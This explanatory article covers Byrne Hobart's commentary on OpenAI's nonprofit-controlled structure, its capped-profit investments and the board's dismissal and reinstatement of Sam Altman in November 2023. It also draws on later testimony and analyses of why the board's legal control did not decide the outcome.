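# Byrne Hobart on OpenAI's nonprofit structure and the November 2023 board crisis

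## Hobart, OpenAI's legal structure and the five days in November 2023

On 17 November 2023 the directors of OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman. By the night of 21 November OpenAI had agreed to take him back, and three of the four directors who had dismissed him were set to leave the board. The directors had this power because they ran the charity that controlled the company. Investors who had put billions of dollars into OpenAI had no vote. Byrne Hobart, who writes a newsletter on finance and technology, commented during the crisis and again three weeks later.

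Hobart founded the newsletter The Diff after working in technology (digital advertising agencies, Yahoo, 21.co) and in finance (the hedge fund SAC Capital, later Point72, and the research firms 7Park Data and M Science). He now advertises an audience of more than 50,000, and lists hedge fund managers, startup founders and venture capitalists among his readers, along with 1.5% of the Forbes 400, the magazine's ranking of the richest Americans. He usually explains a company by asking who pays whom and what each side stands to gain. In The Diff's *Graduating to Parallelized Strategies*, for instance, he considers startups that sell a convenient interface on top of OpenAI's models. He points out that OpenAI knows what each startup pays it, so it can divide the startup's valuation by that bill to rank the features most worth launching itself.

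### What Hobart published on the crisis

Hobart's known commentary on the crisis consists of one podcast conversation, released on three podcasts, and one short written item. He and Erik Torenberg recorded the conversation on the night of Monday 20 November, when Altman seemed bound for a job at Microsoft, a day before OpenAI took him back. It came out on 21 November as *Sam Altman, the Microsoft Bull Case, and AI Live Players* (Hobart and Torenberg, 2023), the third episode of The Riff, a podcast the two hosted together. It also came out as a bonus episode of Econ 102, another podcast that Torenberg co-hosts, and on 24 November on a third podcast, Upstream, as *Byrne Hobart on Sam Altman, Meta vs Google, and Effective Altruism* (Torenberg, 2023).

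The published descriptions of the episode list its topics and chapters but don't give Hobart's answers. The chapters cover why the board had not shared its reasoning, whether Altman would return and, last, whether the dismissal was a coup by effective altruists, members of a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has taken a strong interest in the dangers of AI. These titles are not evidence of what Hobart thinks. About six of the 57 minutes fall under headings on governance and about sixteen under headings on Microsoft, including one on why Hobart was "long" on the company, meaning that he expected its shares to do well. In December he disclosed that he held Microsoft stock, which gave him a financial interest in OpenAI's largest investor.

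The written item is three paragraphs under the heading "OpenAI" in *Graduating to Parallelized Strategies*, the issue of The Diff that Hobart published on 11 December 2023. It is free to read in full and deals mostly with how Altman got other people to accept decisions. Hobart had talked about the company before in From the New World's *Byrne Hobart*, a three-hour interview, apparently from the spring of 2023, that lists OpenAI's funding among its subjects.

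### A charity in control of a company

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit. Its mission was to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of the work people do, benefits all of humanity. A nonprofit can accept donations but has no shares to sell, and by 2019 the founders wanted far more money than donors were likely to give. In March of that year OpenAI (2019) announced a subsidiary, OpenAI LP, which employed around 100 people. The organisation expected to spend billions of dollars on computing power, staff and supercomputers, and it wanted to offer employees startup-like equity.

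OpenAI LP was a limited partnership, in which a general partner manages the business and limited partners contribute money or work for a share of the profits but have no role in management. The nonprofit was the general partner. Investors and employees were limited partners, and all of them signed agreements that the company's obligation to the OpenAI Charter, its published statement of principles, came before their financial interests, even if they lost their whole stake. The paperwork opened with this warning in a large purple box.

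Two further rules limited directors' conflicts of interest. Only a minority of directors could hold a financial stake in the partnership at any time. Only directors without a stake could vote on decisions where the mission might conflict with the interests of investors and employees, including any decision to pay investors.

By 2023 the legal entities had changed and multiplied, though the nonprofit was still at the top. Parr, in *You Can Separate a For-Profit Company From a Nonprofit*, and TechRepublic's *How OpenAI’s Corporate Structure Works and Why Changing It Matters* describe the same chain of control:

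1. The board of directors governed OpenAI, Inc., the charity.
2. OpenAI, Inc. wholly owned a management company, OpenAI GP LLC.
3. OpenAI GP LLC controlled the capped-profit company, by then called OpenAI Global, LLC.

A holding company that pooled the stakes of the nonprofit, employees and investors owned most of OpenAI Global. Microsoft owned a minority stake. An owner could therefore have a large claim on OpenAI's profits but no say in who ran it.

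In an ordinary company, shareholders elect the directors, and the directors hire and dismiss the chief executive. A shareholder who dislikes a dismissal can try to vote the board out. OpenAI differed mainly in that Microsoft and the other investors had no vote over the nonprofit's directors. The nonprofit's bylaws let a majority of directors, four of the six, remove any other director by written consent, without prior warning or a formal meeting.

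OpenAI was open about this with its investors. The capped-profit company's operating agreement, which TechRepublic quotes, advised them to think of an investment "in the spirit of a donation" and added that it was hard to know what role money would play once AGI existed. The board could also decide when OpenAI had reached AGI, at which point Microsoft's licences to its technology would end. Microsoft had accepted a similar limit from the start. Fortune (2019) reported that its 2019 agreement made it OpenAI's preferred partner for commercialising technology short of AGI.

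On paper, the directors could do much more than replace a chief executive. Platformer's *OpenAI's alignment problem* reports that less than two months before the crisis, an interviewer asked one of them, Helen Toner, on stage whether she would really halt the company's work on AGI and move its employees to other projects, and she demurred. Another director, Tasha McCauley, testified about the structure in the lawsuit brought by Elon Musk, a co-founder who left the board in 2018 and accuses OpenAI of abandoning its charitable mission. The Mendocino Voice (2026) reported from the trial that McCauley had thought OpenAI "structured to resist pressure from investors", but the arrangement depended on executives keeping the board informed. Outside directors learn most of what they know about a company from the people they are supposed to supervise.

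The arrangement lasted until October 2025, when the for-profit became a public benefit corporation, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*. The directors of such a company must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' interests.

### The profit cap

The cap governed how much money an investor could take out. For the first round of investors OpenAI set it at 100 times the original investment. An investor who put in $10 million could therefore receive at most

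100 × $10 million = $1 billion.

If the stake would otherwise have paid $1.5 billion, the investor kept $1 billion and the nonprofit received the other $500 million. A $300 million payout fell below the cap, so the investor kept all of it. Until returns reached a hundredfold, a first-round investor had the same reason to want higher profits as an ordinary shareholder.

The cap of 100 times did not apply to every investor, though people often quote it as if it did. OpenAI negotiated the cap with each investor in advance, and in 2019 it expected to offer lower multiples in later rounds as the risk fell. Fortune also reported that later investors would have different caps, and that Microsoft was not part of the first round, which included the venture capital firm Khosla Ventures. Altman said in 2021 that the cap was by then in single digits. At nine times, the same $10 million could return no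 more than $90 million.

The later caps may not have been firm. The Information and The Economist reported in 2023 that the caps would rise by 20% a year from 2025. A cap growing at that rate doubles in about four years and is roughly six times as high after ten, so the threshold at which the nonprofit starts to receive money keeps rising.

The cap on investors' returns determined how the proceeds were divided, not who could dismiss Altman. OpenAI could have capped those returns and still let investors elect the board.

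### From dismissal to reinstatement

The nonprofit had eight directors in March 2019 and six in November 2023. Three of the six worked at OpenAI: Altman; Greg Brockman, its president and board chairman; and Ilya Sutskever, its chief scientist. The other three were independent and held no equity in the company: Adam D'Angelo, chief executive of the question-and-answer site Quora; McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Toner, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, who had joined the board in 2021. Sutskever and the three independent directors voted to remove Altman. Brockman learned of the decision afterwards.

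- Thursday 16 November: the four directors voted to dismiss Altman and make Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, interim chief executive. This date comes from *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*; the public heard nothing until the next day.

- Friday 17 November: the board announced the dismissal, which also removed Altman as a director. In its statement, published by OpenAI (2023), the board wrote that he had been "not consistently candid in his communications with the board", and that this had hindered its work. It gave no examples. The board also took the chairmanship from Brockman but kept him on as an employee. He resigned within hours, Fortune (2023) reported, with a note to staff that he also posted on X.

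- Saturday 18 and Sunday 19 November: Altman and Brockman negotiated with the board over a return. Murati, as Metz (2023), in *Sam Altman is officially reinstated as OpenAI’s CEO*, recounts, moved to rehire Altman, and the board replaced her. Its choice was Emmett Shear, former head of the video-streaming site Twitch.

- Monday 20 November: OpenAI announced Shear's appointment, according to DW's *Sam Altman returns as OpenAI CEO* (2023). Microsoft offered Altman and Brockman jobs leading a new AI research team, and was ready to take their colleagues as well. OpenAI's employees published a letter threatening to leave. They called for the board to resign and for Altman and Brockman to return, and they accused the directors of producing no evidence of wrongdoing and negotiating in bad faith. Fortune (2023) counted over 500 signatures at first, Murati's among them. The total reached about 745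 out of roughly 770 employees. Sutskever signed too, and said publicly that he regretted his part in the dismissal. Hobart and Torenberg recorded their episode that night.

- Tuesday 21 November: late in the evening OpenAI announced an agreement in principle for Altman to return under a new initial board, as PBS's *Sam Altman reinstated as OpenAI CEO with new board* (2023) reported.

- Wednesday 29 November: Altman formally became chief executive again. Murati went back to being chief technology officer, and Brockman returned to help run the company.

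The new board had three members: Bret Taylor, former co-chief executive of the software company Salesforce, as chairman; Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary; and D'Angelo. Of the four directors who had removed Altman, only D'Angelo kept his seat (Fortune, 2024). Altman and Brockman did not regain their seats at this point. Microsoft gained a non-voting observer, who could attend board meetings.

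In their messages to staff on 29 November, Altman wrote that the company had not lost a single employee, and Taylor promised an independent review of what had happened. On 8 December Taylor named the two WilmerHale lawyers who would conduct it. Hobart's written item appeared three days later. He started from a long New York Times account of the weeks before the dismissal, and in particular of a quarrel between Altman and Toner.

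## How Hobart explained the dispute between Altman and the board

Hobart opened the December item by warning readers about boardroom reporting. He wrote that lawyers tell directors how to talk in public, and that each side frames its statements to shape how people will hear the other's. Journalists then add their own biases, and he admitted that The Diff "adds its own spin". He still used the New York Times account, whose many bylines he took as a sign that the reporters had drawn on many long-standing relationships.

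### The quarrel over Toner's paper

In October 2023 Toner, Andrew Imbrie and Owen Daniels published *Decoding Intentions*, a paper about costly signals, which are actions that make a promise believable because anyone who didn't mean it would lose by taking them. One example was Anthropic, a competitor founded by former OpenAI researchers. Anthropic had held back its chatbot, Claude, until another company released a similarly capable product. *Decoding Intentions* described OpenAI's release of ChatGPT less favorably.

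Altman objected to an OpenAI director publishing this. Toner defended the paper, The New Yorker reported, though she later apologised to the board for not anticipating how people might take it. Altman then began approaching other directors, one at a time, about replacing her. According to the New York Times, he told them that McCauley wanted Toner off the board, which McCauley denied.

Hobart called this a "he said, she said" situation and did not try to settle who was right about the paper. He was interested in how a person can get a decision accepted by presenting it as a fait accompli that others only need to go along with. He thought this was an effective way to coordinate people. It also tempts the person using it to claim that an open matter is closed.

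An example, which is not Hobart's, shows why the temptation is strong. Suppose two directors would each accept a colleague's removal if the other had already agreed, but neither would propose it. If someone asks them together, neither agrees. If that person instead tells each of them privately that the other has agreed, both may consent, which makes the false claim true. But if the directors talk to each other first, the person loses both votes and much of their trust.

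### Loopt and the mobile carriers

Hobart's own illustration was Loopt, Altman's first startup. Loopt made a mobile app at a time when reaching phone users meant striking deals with the carriers, the companies that ran the phone networks. There were few of them and they competed hard. A startup that wanted a meeting, Hobart wrote, might proceed like this:

1. Hint to carrier A that carrier B is about to beat an offer from carrier C.
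2. Hint to carrier B that C is about to beat an offer from A.
3. Hint to carrier C that A is about to beat an offer from B.

The startup doesn't need to have any offers at the start. Each carrier takes the meeting because it fears losing to the others, which gives the startup "negotiating leverage out of nothing". Hobart said this works only if the carriers don't compare notes. He described it as something a founder in Altman's position might do and gave no evidence that Altman had done it.

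Hobart credited this kind of process with "a large amount of human progress", then called it "a skill that must be used judiciously". The first judgement has some merit, because founders often have to persuade an investor, a customer and an employee to commit when each is waiting for the others, and somebody has to talk as if the project will happen. Hobart left the reader to decide whether Altman had been judicious with his board.

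The comparison has a weakness that Hobart did not discuss. Rival carriers know that a startup is selling to them, and they have commercial reasons to keep their negotiations from each other. Directors are colleagues who meet regularly, and they are entitled to the truth from the executive they supervise. A bluff that works in three separate sales meetings may therefore fail with a board of six. According to The New Yorker, when OpenAI's directors compared notes, some felt Altman had misrepresented them as supporting Toner's removal.

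### Why one seat mattered

Unlike Hobart, Gwern Branwen, a pseudonymous writer on AI and other subjects, explained the dispute by counting board votes. Gwern, whom Willison (2023) quoted on 22 November, argued that the paper was a pretext for removing Toner. Her removal would have given Altman a temporary majority, which he could have used to appoint a friendly director, then more of them, until he controlled the only body that supervised him. On Gwern's account, the directors knew this and so had been unable to agree on replacements for members who had left. According to press reports collected in Willison's *137 items tagged “openai”*, the board had been fighting for over a year, including over who should fill its empty seats, which supports Gwern's point about the replacements.

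The arithmetic depends on Sutskever, since Brockman was Altman's ally and the other three directors were independent.

| Directors in office | Sutskever sides with | Altman's side | Other side | Majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six | Altman | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Five, without Toner | Altman | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| Six | Independent directors | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| Five, without Toner | Independent directors | 2 | 3 | 3 |

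The board had six directors, so Altman could not remove Toner even with Sutskever's help. He needed either a fourth vote, from D'Angelo or McCauley, or Toner's resignation. Telling one independent director that another had already turned against Toner could have produced either result. The vote count fits Hobart's explanation well, although neither writer made the connection.

The last row of the table is a problem for Gwern's argument. If Sutskever had already turned against Altman, the independent directors could have dismissed Altman with or without Toner, so her seat was less decisive than it looks. They still had reason to hurry, because Sutskever might change his mind, as he did within days. The count shows that Altman stood to gain from Toner's departure, but not that he wanted her gone for that reason, and her paper had in fact annoyed him.

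### What Hobart had written in November

Besides the December item, Hobart discussed the crisis in two November issues of The Diff. The first, *Risk*, published on 20 November, directly addressed the board's motives. He wrote that it was "very unclear" what specific issue had led the board to act. He considered business problems, disagreements over the pace of AI development and personal quarrels all plausible. Any particular theory, he thought, required either that the directors had missed what everyone else could read on Twitter or that someone had just found decisive evidence of dishonesty in a familiar controversy. He expected confident explanations to look foolish within days, or perhaps decades.

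Hobart did defend the board on one point, its decision to give Microsoft only one minute's notice of the dismissal after accusing Altman of a lack of candour. He thought the directors had "a very good defense", because if they saw Microsoft as part of Altman's faction, warning Microsoft meant warning Altman, which would have made a quick dismissal difficult. He concluded that complete candour sometimes conflicts with an organisation's goals. He applied much the same standard to Altman in his December remark about using faits accomplis judiciously.

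In the same issue, Hobart also gave a structural reason for conflict. He compared OpenAI to an oil company controlled by a charity devoted to net zero, or a tobacco company whose owners want to eliminate lung cancer. He argued that even the anti-smoking owners should sell some cigarettes. If one cigarette takes 11 minutes off a smoker's life, selling it serves the owners' purpose when the profit pays for research or lobbying that adds more than 11 minutes of life across the population. But the sale still looks terrible, and nonprofit boards have to care about appearances. On this view, a charity that exists to prevent harm from AI was always likely to find it awkward to own a company that sells AI.

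Hobart did not blame effective altruism in either November issue or in the December item. In a reading list published in The Diff around the start of December, he wrote that the movement had been overrated before the collapse of FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange run by its best-known donor, and was now underrated. He did not connect the movement to OpenAI's board there.

### What the directors and executives later said

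In March 2024, OpenAI published the first formal account of the dismissal, a summary of the WilmerHale review. The lawyers had examined more than 30,000 documents and conducted dozens of interviews. They attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in the relationship and a loss of trust between the board and Altman, not to concerns about product safety, the pace of development or OpenAI's finances. They judged that the board had acted within its discretion, but that Altman's conduct did not require his removal.

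This fits Hobart's December explanation better than his structural one from November. A dispute over whether Altman had misrepresented his colleagues is about trust, and the review did not find that the charity had stopped its company from doing something dangerous. The summary is limited as evidence, though, because OpenAI did not publish the full report, the review concentrated on the events around Altman's removal, and the company commissioned it after he was back in charge.

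Toner gave her side in May 2024, in what Fortune described as her first extensive remarks since the crisis. She accused Altman of repeated dishonesty and cited the attempt to push her out as one of several examples. Two years later, she testified at the Musk trial that there had been "no one single cause", Fortune (2026) reported. The directors had described "a pattern of behavior" that covered Altman's honesty and his resistance to oversight. According to Robertson and Lopatto (2026), who covered the trial for The Verge, Toner said the process began with a conversation in which Sutskever raised serious concerns about Altman.

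According to Sutskever's evidence, the dispute began well before the paper. Reuters reported from the trial in May 2026 that he had been considering acting to remove Altman for at least a year before the vote. At the board's request, he prepared a document that described a "consistent pattern of lying" and accused Altman of setting executives against one another. In the *Videotaped Deposition of Ilya Sutskever*, taken in October 2025, he confirmed that the document was 52 pages long, included screenshots, and went only to the independent directors. He explained that he was having the discussions with those directors.

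Sutskever testified that he later signed the employees' letter supporting Altman to try to keep the company from being destroyed. Signing it did not amount to withdrawing the memo, because he could still have believed that Altman lied while thinking that dismissing him had turned out worse than keeping him.

Murati's testimony was the closest to Hobart's Loopt example. Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026) reported that her concern was about Altman "saying one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another person". A negotiator does this when counterparties don't compare notes, but Altman's counterparties were his own senior staff. Murati also said that he was at times deceptive with her. Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* reported that she said he had "undermined" her.

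An earlier episode was similar. In the winter of 2022, according to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, Altman told the board that a joint safety committee with Microsoft had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4, the model OpenAI was preparing to release. Toner later learned that the committee had approved only one. If that account is right, Altman had presented two unapproved enhancements as approved almost a year before the dispute over Toner's paper.

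Other complaints fit Hobart's explanation less neatly. The Mendocino Voice reported that McCauley testified the board was hearing about a "toxic culture" in which other people copied Altman's dishonesty. This complaint is about how he managed the company, and no single negotiation explains it. She also described growing doubts about whether the board was exercising meaningful oversight just as the stakes for AI safety were about to rise. Even if no particular product led to the dismissal, safety may have mattered indirectly, by making the directors less willing to tolerate an executive they couldn't believe, given what he might soon be building.

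The testimony supports Hobart's account of the mechanism and his description of the paper as the "proximate issue", but it suggests that the paper is unlikely to have been the main cause. A reader who knew only the December item would probably underestimate how long the distrust had been building and how many people inside the company shared it.

### What Altman and his defenders reply

A person familiar with Altman's perspective told The New Yorker that he acknowledged having been "ham-fisted" in trying to get Toner removed, but denied that he had tried to manipulate the board. His account and the board's are closer than they sound, because over a series of private conversations either the speaker or the listener can easily misremember "I think she would support this" as "she supports this."

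Taylor and Summers, members of the new board, replied to Toner in The Economist in May 2024 that they had found Altman forthcoming in six months of almost daily contact. Their experience is relevant, but it covers a period when Altman knew outsiders were watching him closely, and it is weak evidence of what he told other directors in 2023.

The hostile witnesses, Sutskever and Murati, have interests too, since both left to found their own AI companies. Their accounts are also less independent than they look, because Sutskever testified that the two had discussed removing Altman "for a long time". But Sutskever still held a stake in OpenAI worth about $5 billion in November 2025, according to The Star's *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026), so damaging the company would have cost him money.

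At trial, Musk's lawyer cited seven former OpenAI officials who had called Altman untrustworthy, DW reported. OpenAI argued that Musk sued mainly to hurt a competitor of his company xAI. KTVU's *Live updates* reported that the jury sided with Altman and OpenAI. The jury did not decide whether the board had been right to dismiss Altman, because that was not among Musk's claims.

In November 2023, Hobart doubted that a single decisive document existed, and nobody has produced one. Transformer's *Book Review*, which covers two 2025 books about Altman and OpenAI, describes Altman as habitually deceptive but "savvy enough to never leave a fully-smoking gun on the table". His defenders could reply that there would also be no smoking gun if he had done nothing that warranted dismissal. The case against him rests on the number of similar complaints from people who worked closely with him, and it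 is fairly strong.

### Can a board supervise the person who informs it?

Toner testified that the board learned of ChatGPT's launch from social media, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI board learned of ChatGPT launch on social media, former director testifies* (2026). She had seen screenshots on Twitter and was not surprised, because she was used to the board not being well informed.

This failure differs from the ones Hobart described. Directors can catch a false statement about what a colleague thinks by comparing notes, and a false statement about an approval by asking the safety committee. Neither check helps when nobody mentions a product launch, because directors can't ask about something they don't know is happening.

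Hobart came close to making this point in November, when he said that complicated ownership structures often work well for the people in charge, and that the danger lies in the "asymmetry in how well different parties can understand and manipulate that complexity". A week later, in The Diff's *Can Argentina Dollarize?*, he applied a related idea to Microsoft, which had invested $13 billion without getting a board seat or visibility into OpenAI's governance, partly because it feared alarming regulators. He called this "corporate deism", in which a company starts a process and trusts it to run as expected, but lacks the omniscience that would make this safe.

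OpenAI's directors eventually found another source of information in Sutskever, who worked with the executives and sat on the board. He could bring the other directors material that Altman would not have volunteered. But they had this source only because Sutskever chose, after a year of doubts, to share information in secret, and they could not easily check what he gave them. The WilmerHale summary faulted the directors for acting without a full inquiry and without letting Altman respond. Either step would have alerted Altman to what was coming, and Hobart saw the same problem with warning Microsoft.

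A board can therefore supervise an executive who controls most of its information only if it arranges other sources while relations are still good. For example, it can hear regularly from senior staff without the chief executive present, or employ a few people who report only to the directors. Once the directors distrust the chief executive, even asking for these arrangements reveals their distrust to him.

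## Why the board's legal control did not decide the outcome

When Hobart and Torenberg recorded their podcast on the night of 20 November 2023, the directors still had all their legal powers. Emmett Shear, whom they had chosen, was running OpenAI, and no investor could vote them out. Altman seemed to be on his way to Microsoft, but about a day later the directors agreed to have him back.

According to its chapter list, the podcast opened with "non obvious thoughts about governance and legal structures" and returned to OpenAI's structure about halfway through. Hobart and Torenberg also discussed how people in tech were choosing sides online, what OpenAI should do next, Microsoft's "sweetheart deal" and succession plans for its chief executive, Satya Nadella. It isn't clear from the list whether Hobart expected the board to lose. *OpenAI, Investing Bets, and Social Media Paradigms* (Hobart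 and Torenberg, 2023), the previous episode, came out the day before the dismissal. It began with Hobart's reaction to the latest developments at OpenAI, but no chapter title mentions the nonprofit or the profit cap.

Hobart's views on Microsoft warrant some caution because he owned shares in it. His disclosure in The Diff, which gave no amounts, also listed Amazon and Meta. Amazon was a large investor in Anthropic, so his financial interests were mixed.

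Hobart described Microsoft's position most clearly a week after the podcast, with the phrase "corporate deism". Microsoft got one minute's notice, which supports his point about how little it knew. But the comparison fails on what Microsoft did next, because a deist god does not intervene in the world after creating it, and Microsoft intervened within three days.

### What the directors needed from other people

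In June 2023 Altman told Bloomberg, "The board can fire me, I think that's important." After the crisis, *Sam Altman’s Second Coming Sparks New Fears of the AI Apocalypse* (Guest and Meaker, 2023) quoted the philosopher Toby Ord's reply, "It turns out that they couldn't fire him, and that was bad." The directors did fire Altman, so Ord was literally wrong, but they then failed to run OpenAI without him.

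The financial columnist Matt Levine imagined a case in which legal control would have been enough. In his hypothetical, OpenAI has a superintelligence, and its board sends the investors a cheque for their capped return and says goodbye. The investors "had no legal recourse", because they had agreed to these terms. Levine's imaginary board can do this because it no longer needs anything from them. The real board still needed a great deal from other people, and it lost control of events roughly as follows:

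1. The board dismissed Altman, as it had the right to do.
2. OpenAI's researchers and engineers objected. They could resign, and few other people could do their work.
3. Microsoft supplied the computing power. Altman had once told an interviewer that without Microsoft's servers OpenAI's work would be "effectively paralyzed", according to *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a chapter that the Harvard Law Review published in 2025.
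4. Microsoft also held a perpetual licence to OpenAI's technology short of AGI, including its source code and model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Ben Thompson, a technology analyst, stressed this in Stratechery's *OpenAI’s Misalignment and Microsoft’s Gain*, written before Altman's return.
5. Employees who moved to Microsoft could therefore carry on with much of the same work. The directors would have kept control of a company without most of its staff.

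Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's models made the employees' threat to leave much worse for the board. Without it, the employees would have had to rebuild the models at Microsoft, which would have given the directors time to recruit. The licence's exception for AGI didn't help the board, since nobody could plausibly have claimed that OpenAI's existing models qualified.

The directors kept ChatGPT, which Thompson called OpenAI's trump card. It had more than 100 million weekly users and over $1 billion in revenue. But it was far from profitable, and a former employee described OpenAI to Platformer as "a money incinerator". Microsoft had not yet paid out much of the money it had committed. A board that held out would soon have had to ask investors for more money, just after showing them how little say they had.

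Microsoft was also exposed, because it had built OpenAI's models into Windows and Office and was investing in infrastructure designed for OpenAI. Its shares fell when the news broke. Microsoft could threaten to switch off OpenAI's servers, but doing so would have damaged a company whose next models it was counting on. Offering jobs to OpenAI's staff would hurt Microsoft less. At 11:53 p.m. Pacific time on Sunday, a few hours before the US stock market opened, Nadella announced that he was hiring Altman and Brockman, "together with colleagues". He also demanded changes to OpenAI's nonprofit governance, according to Scientific American's *OpenAI’s Soap Opera Collapse Bodes Ill for AI Benefiting Humanity*.

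### One employee's choice

OpenAI's employees also had reason to worry about a pending tender offer, in which investors would buy some of their equity at a price that valued the company at about $86 billion. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* recounts that after the dismissal, investors were pulling out of these sales and considering marking OpenAI's equity down to zero. The sale eventually closed in February 2024. The chapter puts the valuation then at $80 billion, up from $29 billion the previous year.

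A hypothetical employee holds equity that would sell for $2 million at the $86 billion valuation. The same stake was worth about $670,000 at $29 billion, so most of her wealth was recent and existed only on paper. In this example, she loses the chance to sell if she leaves. Finding a job on her own would cost her $100,000 in lost pay, while Microsoft's package would be worth $500,000 more to her than her current salary. The table shows what she can expect if Altman does not return.

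| Her choice | Sale 90% likely under the board | Sale 10% likely under the board |
|---|---|---|
| Stay at OpenAI | $1.8 million | $200,000 |
| Resign with no offer | −$100,000 | −$100,000 |
| Resign and join Microsoft | $500,000 | $500,000 |

If the sale is likely to go ahead, she stays, whatever Microsoft offers. If the sale is in doubt but she has no offer, she still stays, and directors who know this can ignore her threat to resign. She leaves only when the sale is in doubt and Microsoft has a job for her. With these numbers, the sale's chances under the board have to fall below

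$500,000 ÷ $2 million = 25%.

She may not want to work at Microsoft. Her best result is $2 million, which she gets if Altman returns and the sale goes through. The job offer is her fallback, and it helps her mainly by making the directors believe she would leave.

The example's middle row is too pessimistic. Skilled AI developers were in great demand, and many at OpenAI could have found good jobs within days. For them, Microsoft's offer mattered more as a way to move together than as a salary. If ten people resign, the sale may survive, but if 700 do, investors have almost nothing left to buy. Each signature on the staff letter therefore made staying less attractive to everyone else, just as each withdrawal in a bank run gives other depositors a reason to withdraw. Fan and Nguyen (2025), in *Novel Corporate Governance Structures*, quote the signatories' statement that Microsoft had "assured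 us that there are positions for all OpenAI employees". An offer limited to the best fifty researchers would have given the rest good reason to hesitate.

The order of events fits this explanation fairly well. Fan and Nguyen recount that by Saturday, sources were saying the board wanted Altman back because of pressure from investors and employees. He had no public offer from Microsoft yet, and the directors held out and appointed Shear. They settled only after Microsoft's offer and the staff letter. But Sutskever had also changed sides by then, so the sequence can't show how much the offer mattered by itself.

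The employees' letter also can't show how much they cared about the money. In *Rose Chan Loui on OpenAI's gambit to ditch its nonprofit*, Chan Loui says that of course they all wanted Altman back, because "they all have an interest in the for-profit". She adds that OpenAI had moved the nonprofit's original employees into the for-profit, which left few people to stand up for the charity. The signatories instead wrote that the directors had undermined OpenAI's mission and were "incapable of overseeing" the company, and they rejected the argument that OpenAI was moving too fast to be safe. Many probably believed this and also wanted to sell their equity. Because the board gave way, nobody found out how many would have left.

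### Private chats and public silence

The news also travelled fast among people with jobs and money to offer. In his December item, Hobart cited the New York Times account that, on the day of the dismissal, someone texted "Sam is out" to a private WhatsApp group of more than 100 Silicon Valley chief executives, including Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Drew Houston of Dropbox. Hobart wrote in The Diff that group chats are "an opaque medium, but they're an important one". He thought people underestimate their influence because they are hard for outsiders to read.

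Hobart's remark about the WhatsApp group fits his Loopt example, in which a founder's bluff works as long as the phone carriers don't talk to each other. The directors' plan similarly depended on secrecy, and it stopped working once employees, investors and executives could all talk to one another. An employee whose colleagues tell her they are signing knows she won't be resigning alone. Hobart didn't claim that the WhatsApp group helped Altman return, though, and one text message is no evidence that it did.

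Altman also handled publicity better than the board. Platformer says his posts on X, coordinated with allies inside OpenAI, made him look like "a deposed elected official" about to return to power. The directors published almost nothing after their first statement.

### What the directors got in return for leaving

Legal control still gave the directors bargaining power. After Sutskever changed sides, the three independent directors held three of the four remaining seats, so Altman needed their agreement. He and Brockman came back without board seats, D'Angelo stayed on, and the new board promised an investigation. The employees had asked for Bret Taylor and Will Hurd as new lead independent directors, but only Taylor joined the initial board.

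The departing directors had bargained for these concessions but couldn't enforce them after leaving, and the concessions didn't last well. Altman later returned to the board. In *OpenAI #16*, a newsletter instalment, the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz calls the investigation "mostly fake" because it looked only at narrow claims of possible crimes and ended without a published report. OpenAI published only the WilmerHale summary.

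### Was the nonprofit form the mistake?

Thompson argued that the directors "ultimately had no leverage" because they weren't running a for-profit company with enough capital to be independent. He said OpenAI had ruled out a traditional venture capital deal and then discovered how much computing power it needed, so it gave Microsoft rights to its technology in exchange for cloud credits. He didn't accuse the directors of exceeding their authority, because their duty was to the mission and they were doing their job if they believed Altman was failing it. He had previously worried about the opposite problem, that an executive with no equity and no shareholders to answer to would have too few constraints.

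Thompson was right that OpenAI depended on Microsoft, but the nonprofit form explains only part of that dependence. Anthropic was a for-profit public benefit corporation, and it had also made deals with large cloud companies, Google and Amazon. Thompson thought its position as an independent company looked "increasingly tenuous". Training these models costs so much that almost any startup needs a rich partner. A conventional OpenAI could have sold uncapped shares to many investors and perhaps got better terms from Microsoft. But those investors would have elected the directors and would probably have restored Altman themselves. Thompson's alternative would have made OpenAI a more reliable business partner, but it would have given up the independence from investors that the founders had wanted.

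*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* puts more of the blame on how OpenAI paid people. The title comes from the economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales, who argued that public companies tend to shed their social commitments. In their model, a bidder offers to buy a company and make it more profitable by, say, polluting more. Each small shareholder knows one vote won't decide the outcome, so even those who dislike pollution sell. Boards that want to keep control adopt the profitable policy before a bidder can.

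OpenAI had protected itself against pressure for profit by giving its investors no vote. But it paid its employees and Microsoft partly in equity. The chapter calls them "superstakeholders" because they stood to gain from higher profits and, unlike the investors, could cripple the company by withholding something it needed.

This explanation is better than Thompson's but needs one correction. The employees had power because they were hard to replace, not because they held equity. If OpenAI had paid them entirely in cash, they could still have resigned, and the unexplained dismissal of a popular chief executive would still have alarmed them. Equity made them more likely to side with Altman, and the stalled sale gave them a deadline.

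This problem is hard to fix, even with the chapter's proposed remedies. A company could grant employees more shares if it avoids AI accidents, but such awards usually run for about three years, while some dangers may take decades to appear. It could also pay staff in cash raised through bonds that it need not repay if it meets its social goals. But buyers of those bonds would in effect be donors if the company met those goals, and OpenAI had already found that donations could not cover its costs.

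### Could a better-prepared board have won?

The other explanation is that the directors handled the dismissal badly, which Platformer's account of the first weekend supports. The day after the board's unexplained accusation against Altman, Sutskever told staff that removing him was necessary to ensure that AGI benefits humanity, which some took to mean that OpenAI was moving too fast. Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, ruled out malfeasance and any problem with finances, safety or security, and Shear ruled out a specific disagreement about safety. By Monday these statements had nearly cleared Altman, although the independent directors had Sutskever's 52-page memo against him.

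The timing was also poor. If the directors had waited until the tender offer closed, employees would have had money in the bank and less to lose. The directors could also have secured a successor who would stay on their side, since Murati did not. But asking Microsoft in advance to guarantee its support would have carried the same risk Hobart saw in warning the company at all.

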